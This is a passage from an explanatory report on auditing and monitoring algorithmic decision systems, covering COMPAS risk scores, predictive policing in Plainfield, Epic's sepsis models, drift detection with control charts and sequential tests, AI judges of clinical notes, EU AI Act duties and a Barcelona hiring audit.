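But the gap can still harm people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high score leads to a longer sentence. If a high score added 12 months, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than White defendants (12 × (0.449 − 0.235)). If a high score led to help with housing or work instead, the gap in sensitivity would matter more, because White defendants who needed the help would be more likely to miss it. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up, which is a political and moral choice that depends on what a court does with the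 score.

Calibration is also a weak guarantee of fairness. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that someone can manipulate a score by ignoring information while the score still appears calibrated, and compares this to redlining, in which lenders refused whole neighbourhoods. Suppose half the people in a district have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. A lender that looks only at the district can give everyone a score of 70%, which is calibrated, and refuse them all because its cut-off is 80%.

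COMPAS was not equally well calibrated for men and women. ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who interpreted the rating the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. A developer can correct this gap by recalibrating the score for women, so the theorem does not make it unavoidable.

### Arrests as a record of crime

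The COMPAS figures count arrests, and the theorem assumes that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups commit an offence within two years, but police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 30% and 20%. A score could be perfectly calibrated to these records and rate the first group as one and a half times as risky as the second, although both offend at the same rate. An auditor with only the arrest records could not detect this, just as a check against spending would have missed the bias in the hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined.

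Violent crime is probably a better outcome to measure because records of it depend less on where officers patrol, but it is harder to predict. According to ProPublica, only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so.

Software that forecasts where crime will occur creates another problem, because the police response to its forecasts can change the crime records. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and residents report 30 in each. One district had slightly more recorded crime last month by chance, so the software assigns it eight of the city's ten patrols. If each patrol discovers three further offences, police will record 54 crimes in that district and 36 in the other. The forecast will appear correct, and the software will use the new figures to make the next one.

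This feedback is likely to be strongest for offences such as drug possession, which victims seldom report. But patrols may also deter crime, which would make a correct forecast look wrong. An auditor therefore needs to know where the patrols went.

### Testing crime forecasts in Plainfield

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes a test in which patrols had little chance to affect the result. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, subscribed to forecasts from Geolitica, formerly PredPol. Officials told the journalists that they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols. Officers had visited only 129 of the 23,760 forecast locations at the relevant times. The journalists excluded those 129 from the main analysis, but including them made no significant difference.

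Each forecast specified a type of crime, a box about 500 feet square and a police shift of just under 12 hours. The Markup counted a forecast as correct if police had a report of that type of crime in the box during the shift. It used 600-foot boxes to allow for imprecise addresses. The data cover February to December 2018.

| | Forecasts | Correct forecasts | Reported crimes | Reported crimes that matched a forecast |
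|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All forecast types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) emphasises the share of forecasts that were correct. That share is low partly because the software made about 80 forecasts a day, while the city had only about one reported crime a day of the relevant types. Even if every crime had matched one forecast, only about 1.4% of forecasts would have been correct. The share of crimes that matched a forecast is more informative.

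An auditor needs a baseline to interpret that share. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the same number of boxes placed at random would have caught roughly 2% of robberies and assaults and 3% of burglaries. The software caught 14% of robberies and assaults and 7% of burglaries, although with only eight burglaries the second result may be luck. For robberies and assaults, the forecasts did considerably better than random placement, though The Markup described them as slightly better than throwing darts at a map. But random boxes are an easy baseline to beat, because crime tends to cluster in a few places. The Markup cites a study in which half of Seattle's reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of its blocks. A better test would compare the forecasts with boxes placed at the previous year's worst locations. Officers in Elgin, Illinois, told their police chief that they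 could make similar predictions from experience.

Unreported crime could make the forecasts look worse than they were. A 2019 government report found that 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. If the software predicted unreported robberies and assaults as well as reported ones, its share of correct forecasts would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

The results come from one small city, Plainfield, and Geolitica had warned Elgin that its software might not work well in places with little crime. The company planned to close at the end of 2023, so the results are historical.

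There is limited evidence that this software's forecasts feed back into police records. In an earlier investigation of 38 police departments, The Markup and Gizmodo found that forecasts disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same whether or not the software forecast a crime that day. No department could identify an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast. If officers mostly ignored the software, it may have had little effect on later records.

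### Epic's first sepsis model

Audits of hospital software also depend on how the auditor defines the outcome, even though hospitals observe their patients closely. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released its first sepsis warning score in 2018. Epic measured an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own tests, according to Yang and colleagues.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that the model had an AUROC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and 12% of its flags were correct. It flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of the sepsis cases. These were the patients an alert was most likely to help.

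In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference from Epic's results to the definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but cause the model to miss even more cases. It also could not improve the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

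### Predictions made after treatment has begun

Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion can make a model's warnings seem earlier than they are. Suppose a patient's score is low at nine o'clock. At ten, a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the order raises the score above the alert threshold. At eleven, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An auditor who counts every prediction before eleven will credit the model with an hour's warning, although the doctor acted first.

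The tests of Epic's first model that Yang and colleagues discuss come from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Kamran's team used records of 77,582 hospital stays and took the patient's highest score during each period as the prediction.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
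| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before signs of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Excluding predictions made after the formal onset of sepsis therefore removes only part of the problem. The model has less information earlier in a stay, which may explain some of the decline in the last row.

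### The updated sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They collected scores as the model produced them, after the hospitals had begun to use it. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model identified 60% of sepsis cases.

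| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value for the whole visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model did better than the old one at every site. The old model's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model's AUROC fell only slightly when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Its correct flags came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

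The threshold varied too much between hospitals for one to safely copy another's. False alarms were also common, because sepsis is rare and the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

Excluding some patients makes the model's sensitivity look higher than it would be in practice. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. If those patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

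The researchers found no major differences in AUROC by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those they associated with each group's sepsis rate. This is reassuring about how well the model ranks patients within each group. But AUROC does not measure errors at a particular threshold, so a single threshold could still miss more cases in one group than another.

The alerts may also have affected the recorded outcome. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if the patient received a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore contribute to a recorded case of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. This may also bias the comparison with the old model, because only the new model was sending alerts during the study. Wong and colleagues point out that overall sepsis rates did not change after the switch, and that the old model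 had previously sent alerts in the same way. These facts make a large bias less likely, but the alerts could still have changed which patients were recorded as having sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the model without showing staff its scores during 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. With the definition that Wong and colleagues used, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. It did not fall when they used orders for cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off.

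The mix of patients also raised the overall AUROC. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, which is more relevant to a hospital that wants to find sepsis among its inpatients.

Even a real early warning may come too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis that many models learn to predict. Eight cases are too few to establish a general figure, but the survey suggests that auditors should measure warning time from when clinicians would start treatment.

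### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Audits of past records often have selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determined which people's outcomes could be observed. Suppose 100 defendants have a high risk score. A judge releases the 40 who seem safest in person, and 10 of them reoffend, so the records show a reoffending rate of 25%. If 36 of the 60 people in jail would also have reoffended had they been released, the true rate is 46%. An auditor who relied on the records would wrongly conclude that the score exaggerated risk.

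ProPublica dealt with part of this problem in one of its analyses by excluding the time people spent in jail. This avoids counting them as law-abiding when they had no chance to reoffend. But it assumes that they would otherwise have behaved like people with similar scores who were free, and no one can check that from the records.

A lender likewise has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. It can measure how many of its borrowers default, but not the model's sensitivity or false positive rate for all applicants. If the model underestimates a group's ability to repay, refusing members of that group prevents the lender from collecting the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

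Hospitals usually observe every patient's outcome, but treatment changes that outcome. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating, the recorded positive predictive value is 10%, although 40% of the warnings were right. If staff had ignored the alerts, it would have been 40%. Treatment therefore makes the score look less accurate here, whereas the bias in the sepsis study ran the other way because treatment helped to define a case.

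In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect of treatment on the measured performance of a published hospital model. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell sharply, although the model's true ability to predict had not changed. A hospital that relied on the measured AUROC might therefore abandon a model because it had prompted effective treatment.

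### Partial remedies

Running a medical score silently, as at Mass General Brigham, keeps it from influencing treatment during the test. This approach relies on patients and care staying similar once the hospital starts to use the alerts. It is much less useful for bail or lending, because judges and lenders would still decide who was released or received a loan, leaving the same gaps in the records.

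Random exceptions can fill those gaps. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off, accepting some losses, to learn how often they repay. A large enough sample would give reliable results for those applicants. A hospital could withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. Releasing defendants at random would also raise objections.

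Differences between decision-makers sometimes help to fill in missing outcomes. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and those defendants' outcomes can be observed. This method works only if the assignment is truly random, and it provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

Statistical adjustment is easier but needs a stronger assumption. The auditor estimates the missing outcomes from people with similar records, such as released defendants of the same age with the same criminal history. If the judge detained people because of something absent from the file, such as a threat made in court, the estimates will be wrong. An auditor who doesn't want to make this assumption can report the range of possible results. In the bail example, the reoffending rate could be anywhere from 10%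 to 70%. This range is too wide to be of much use, but it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction for medical alerts:

true PPV = observed PPV − (effect of the model on the rate of the outcome) / (share of patients flagged)

Suppose the hospital that prevented 30 cases has 1,000 patients. The model flagged 10% of them and reduced deterioration by 3 percentage points, so the true value is 0.10 − (−0.03 / 0.10), or 0.40.

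The auditor can estimate the 3 points by multiplying the increase in the share of patients treated after the hospital introduced the model by the treatment's average effect. For example, if the share rose from 5% to 15% and treatment reduces the risk by 30 points on average, the result is 10% × 30 points, or 3 points. But this requires an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get because doctors usually treat sicker patients. The method worked well in simulations designed to give it the correct inputs. It also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient, so it does not fit Epic's sepsis model, which makes a new prediction every 15 minutes.

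Developers can also change what the model predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends "prediction under intervention", in which a model estimates what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. The ideal training data come from randomised trials. Developers who use ordinary records again have to assume that the data include every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

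## Monitoring a system while it is in use

An audit of past records covers only a period that has ended. Deployment monitoring repeats the audit's measurements while the system is in use, so that somebody can correct a new fault before it affects many more people.

### The parts of a monitoring system

Monitoring starts with a log of each decision. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Rodman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record for every use of a model in medicine. Its nine fields include the model's version, the inputs, the output that staff saw and, where possible, what happened to the patient. The log should also show what staff did in response to the output. If patients start to deteriorate more often despite a model's alerts, the hospital needs to know whether the alerts have become less accurate or nurses have stopped responding to them.

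Even a complete log may not show why someone acted. Noori's team recorded 223,840 predictions for 212 patients in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Laboratory testing increased after the system's alerts, but the patients' deterioration could have caused both the alerts and the tests.

The monitoring team also needs a statistic to track, such as the share of true cases the system misses in each group, and a reference period that shows its normal values. The team should set the alarm threshold in advance. A named person must have the duty to investigate an alarm and the authority to switch the system off. Measuring a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. British police forces, for example, wanted to keep using a face search that they knew was biased.

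### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the share of true cases, or in the link between the inputs and the outcome. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) explains that some of these changes are easier for a monitor to detect than others before outcomes are known. The examples here are for a hospital warning score.

| What changes | Example | Visible before outcomes arrive? |
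|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new clinic refers older patients | Yes |
| Share of true cases | An infection becomes more common in winter | Partly |
| Link between inputs and outcome | A new treatment lowers the risk for patients with the same readings | No, if the inputs stay the same |

A change in the share of true cases can make a model look worse even if its error rates have not changed. Suppose a clinical risk score has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10. If the share of true cases falls from 10% to 5%, the score's positive predictive value falls from 47% to 30%. Nurses will notice more false alarms, but retraining the model may not help.

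Some changes in a model's performance are temporary. In New York, Noori's team logged about 2.9 million predictions from a model that estimates which patients will miss an appointment. During severe weather, more patients missed appointments and the model's AUROC fell. A clinic could reasonably ignore the score during storms and leave the model unchanged.

### The Clalit case

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care in the next year. The prediction helps determine how soon a nurse follows up, between six months and two years. The model has 48 inputs, and its developers trained it on data from 2018.

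In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring software detected a shift in one of the model's inputs, each patient's latest blood test result for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase (LDH). Staff traced the shift to a new testing kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March. The shift was gradual because the model used each patient's old result until their next test. The patients were no more or less ill than before, but the same LDH result could now mean something different.

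Noori and colleagues simulated the effect by running the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected risk score was wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. Noori and colleagues argue that small shifts like this could lead to clinically meaningful errors. But the simulated errors were modest, and few would have changed the date of a nurse's call.

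The case is good evidence that monitoring inputs can reveal a technical change within months, long before a year's outcomes are available. It does not show that the model had become noticeably less accurate or that the alarm protected any patient. The same shift in a more influential input could have done much more damage.

### Control charts

A small deterioration may never produce one month bad enough to attract attention. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

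S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is this month's result, k is the level above which results count as evidence of a problem, and S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. Suppose a hospital tracks the share of true cases that its score fails to flag, called the miss rate. It sets k at 0.12 and the alarm threshold at 0.08.

| Month | Miss rate | Previous total + miss rate − 0.12 | New total |
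|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The alarm sounds in month four. A rule that reacted only to a monthly miss rate above 0.20 would not have detected the trend. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good months does not offset a later deterioration.

The same settings can work well in a large hospital and badly in a small one. If the true miss rate stays at 0.10, a hospital with 100 true cases a month will get a false alarm about once every nine years. A hospital with 25 will get one about every eight months, because its monthly rate varies much more by chance. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. This trade-off is a serious problem when monitoring minority groups, which may have only a few true cases a month.

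A chart also depends on a good reference period. Noori's team used a CUSUM chart in Bern to track differences in predictive performance between groups of patients. They estimated the normal level and variation of these differences from the first two of about six time windows. Two values are far too few to estimate normal variation, so this chart is better as a demonstration than as a reliable monitor.

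### Why repeated tests give false alarms

An auditor might run an ordinary significance test every month and raise an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. If nothing is wrong, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 12 independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Over five years, it is 95%.

Retesting all the accumulated data each month also raises the risk of a false alarm. The risk rises more slowly than when each month's data is tested separately, because the tests share data, but it keeps rising for as long as the tests continue. Using a stricter significance level for each test solves the problem if the auditor plans a fixed number of tests, such as 12, but monitoring usually has no planned end.

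Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. The sequential probability-ratio test, an older example, compares how likely the results would be with and without a specified fault, and updates the comparison after each result. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites its retrospective use in two British medical scandals, on deaths after heart surgery at Bristol and deaths among the patients of the murderer Harold Shipman.

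A newer approach treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender approves applicants from groups A and B at the same rate. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and repeatedly draws one new applicant from each group. Before seeing each pair of decisions, the auditor bets a share λ of the money that the lender will approve only the applicant from A. The money then changes as follows:

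W(t) = W(t−1) × (1 + λD(t))

D(t) is 1 if the lender approves only the applicant from A, −1 if it approves only the one from B, and 0 if it treats both alike. If the approval rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, so the auditor can't expect to make money. The chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks. Reaching £20 is therefore evidence of unequal rates at the usual 5% level. Solozobov describes such methods as valid no matter when the auditor stops.

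If the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, an auditor who bets a fifth of the money each time will typically need about 100 pairs to reach £20. If the rates are 60% and 55%, the auditor will typically need about 1,200 pairs, even with the best fixed bet of about a tenth of the money. An auditor who suspects bias in either direction can split the £1 between two opposite bets. A significant result shows only that approval rates differ, so the auditor still needs to investigate the cause.

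Betting works less well when a fair system later becomes unfair. If both groups have a 60% approval rate, an auditor who keeps betting a fifth of the money will typically have less than a penny left after 500 pairs, so a later bias would take much longer to detect. The CUSUM's lower limit of zero avoids this delay, but the chart will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. A lender could reasonably use a CUSUM to prompt internal checks, and use a sequential test to produce evidence that it might have to defend in court.

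### When outcomes arrive months late

A lender that counts a default as three missed monthly payments within a year must wait a year for complete results on January's loans. It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. Solozobov calls the wait for outcomes a "blind period" and examines which proxy measures can provide a warning in the meantime.

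The most common proxy is a change in the distribution of scores or inputs. Financial firms often measure it with the Population Stability Index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of applicants in score band i during the reference period and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose the low, middle and high bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants last year and now hold 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is 0.24, above the usual warning level of 0.2. Solozobov points out that this level is a rule of thumb with no known error rate. The model might also be scoring the new applicants correctly, in which case the shift is harmless.

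A lender can also project final results from early ones. If 30% of past defaults occurred by the fourth month and 1.5% of new borrowers have defaulted by then, about 5% will eventually default. This projection will be wrong if borrowers have started to default earlier or later than they used to.

Some monitoring software estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own risk scores, which works only while the model is calibrated. According to Solozobov, these estimates typically overstate performance when the link between inputs and outcomes changes, which is when a lender most needs an accurate figure.

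Solozobov tested a combination of proxies on about 590,000 card transactions, some of them fraudulent, with artificial drift and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. The proxies detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the link between the inputs and fraud. Any method that examines only inputs and scores has this limit, because neither changes when only that link does.

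The experiment used no loan data, but the limit also applies to lending. If job losses make borrowers default more often than earlier borrowers with identical applications, the lender's charts of input data will stay flat, and the first evidence of the change will be missed payments. Until repayment outcomes are known, a lender should treat stable proxy measures as weak evidence that its model still works, especially after a change in the economy.

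### How long an audit result holds

An employer that uses a language model through an outside provider may not know when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how such changes affect fairness results. The study asked models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, when the founders differed only in their names, pronouns and universities. It made 248,400 requests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

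Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini retested it using the same dated version name and identical prompts. Founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received on average €16,950 more than founders from less prestigious universities in 2025, and €12,966 more in 2026. The advantage of French names over White American ones disappeared.

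Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed significantly (p = 0.005). No single effect had changed significantly under the stricter test, which accounts for the small number of names and for multiple comparisons. The test five weeks later detected no change from September 2026. The results suggest that the model's behaviour changed over the year, but they can't show when or why.

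Replacement models differed more. Founders from elite universities had a funding rate 7 percentage points higher than other founders with DeepSeek's 2025 model, and 33 points higher with its successor. Among founders who received money, however, the elite-university advantage in the amount received fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

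The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the original test, across five providers. Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias, but that an audit result applies only to the date of the test. The evidence supports a shared bias toward elite universities, but GPT-4.1's preference for French names disappeared, so other biases may not last.

Facchini also examined the providers' terms. Their stated notice periods before retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a model's retirement, although their stated period was six. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a customer could keep using the old name and receive a different model.

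A yearly audit, like the one New York requires for hiring tools, can become out of date well before the next one if the model changes. Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever the model changes and recording the model version with every response. To detect changes, an employer can also rerun a fixed set of paired applications each month and plot the gap in results within pairs on a control chart. Companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers have less need for these monthly tests because they decide when to replace the model.

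### AI judges of clinical AI

Software now writes medical notes faster than clinicians can check them. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one company's product drafts notes for more than a million appointments a week. Some developers therefore use an AI judge, a model that grades another model's output against written criteria.

The judge can miss the errors that matter most, for example when a note leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight judge designs were good at detecting added or altered content but little better than chance at distinguishing complete notes from versions with a fact removed. In another, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe.

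When unsafe notes are rare, overall agreement with clinicians can hide this failure, just as accuracy can for a warning score, so the hospital needs to know what share of unsafe notes the judge detects. Results can also depend heavily on how the developer words the judge's instructions. In an audit of three commercial products, changing the wording raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

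Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the notes the judge passed, without seeing its verdicts. If they find four serious omissions in 200 such notes, the estimated rate is 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 5%. Reviewing only the notes the judge flagged would not give this estimate.

They also propose a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians disagree with the judge. An increase might mean that the judge has changed, that the note-writing software has changed, or that doctors are seeing different patients. To help separate these causes, the hospital can have the judge regrade the same set of clinician-labelled notes, since a change in those grades would mean that the judge has changed.

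If developers use the judge's scores to choose between versions of the software, they may select one that makes more of the errors the judge can't detect. The scores will then rise while the notes get worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want independent clinicians to compare the new version with the old one on cases the developers have never used. Their article presents no new experiment, so these safeguards still need to be tested. The case for random human review is still strong, because no automatic alarm can respond to an error that the judge misses.

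### What monitoring misses

A control chart detects departures from a reference period, so it will not detect a fault that was already present in that period. The hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness could have produced steady charts for years while it underestimated Black patients' needs. Somebody therefore has to audit the system before its early results are used as the reference.

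An institution also cannot monitor differences between groups it does not record. A hiring platform with no information on disability cannot detect that it has begun to reject more disabled applicants. Even when the information exists, an overall average can hide such a change. If a group makes up 3% of true cases and its miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall miss rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

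Some harms never enter the log. An applicant may abandon an inaccessible online test before the system creates a record, or a wrongly flagged person may lose a day's wages after a police stop. Noori and colleagues note that hospital logs would also miss staff members' use of chatbots on their own phones. They warn that an institution with targets based on its log may lower its failure count by recording fewer kinds of event. A falling count is therefore convincing evidence of fewer failures only if the recording rules have stayed the same.

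### Legal duties after release

The EU's AI Act imposes its main obligations on "high-risk" systems. Most of these obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

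Article 72 of the Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to have a monitoring plan. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (Springlex, 2024). The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, so a developer could have little evidence about errors in real investigations.

The start date of this duty is less clear, because the postponement covers a different chapter of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reports that the duties to monitor and to report serious incidents have applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. That reading may be wrong, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. For the same reason, regulators would probably struggle to enforce Article 72 against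 hiring, lending or policing software before December 2027.

The regulation covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using an old, unchanged hiring tool outside the rules, and its developer would have a reason to avoid a major redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they have not changed. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

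In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with their devices. Reporting depends on somebody recognising that the software contributed to the harm, which is difficult when the software fails to give a warning.

The FDA also lets manufacturers agree in advance on how they will change and test an AI device, so they do not need a new authorisation for every update. Abou Mrad and colleagues explain that its guidance on these plans calls for a justified standard of correctness and for test data kept separate from development. The guidance sets no minimum performance for AI judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, which creates no legal duty, the FDA suggested that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests after a modification,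 and asked how they should evaluate an AI system that supervises another.

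## Whole-process audits and field trials

Monitoring covers only the system chosen for it, but what happens to an applicant or a patient also depends on who enters the pool, which other tools are used before and after the score, how staff interpret the score, and whether anyone has time to respond. An accurate score with equal error rates can therefore still lead to unfair decisions, or to no useful decision. A whole-process audit follows people through these steps, and a field trial measures what changes when an institution introduces the tool.

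### How small gaps multiply

In this invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to an employer.

| Stage | Passed, group A | Passed, group B | Impact ratio at this stage | Impact ratio since application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV software | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recruiter | 200 of 500 | 162 of 450 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Interview panel | 100 of 200 | 73 of 162 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

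Each stage passes the four-fifths rule on its own, but the stages combined fail it after the interviews. An auditor who tested only the CV software would report a ratio of 0.90.

Gaps at different stages can also cancel out. If software passes women at 0.8 times the rate of men and recruiters then pass women at 1.25 times the rate of men, the overall rates are equal, but the software may have rejected good candidates whom no recruiter saw. An auditor needs the rates at each stage as well as the overall rates. None of these rates include people who never applied, for example because the employer's advertisement did not reach them.

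### Seven stages at a Barcelona employment agency

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency. Eticas carried out the audit as part of an EU research project. The service has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search terms.
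4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. The platform returns a set of profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

The records cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. They do not include candidates' qualifications or experience, the analysts' search terms, or the profiles that the platform left out. The candidate's gender is missing from 24% of records.

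Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93, but the shortlists were less even.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
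| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In 15 of 20 sectors, women were also matched to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than men were.

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appear in the 497,000 records. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age and sex, and nobody logs when they do. However, even severe discrimination would probably leave a few older people in the data, so somebody may have removed their records, a possibility Galdón-Clavell acknowledges.

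A test of TalentClue alone could show how it ranks profiles for a fixed search. It would miss the analysts' choice of filters and search terms, their selection from the results, and anyone absent from the database. The vendor did not disclose its matching method or any fairness results to the agency or the auditor.

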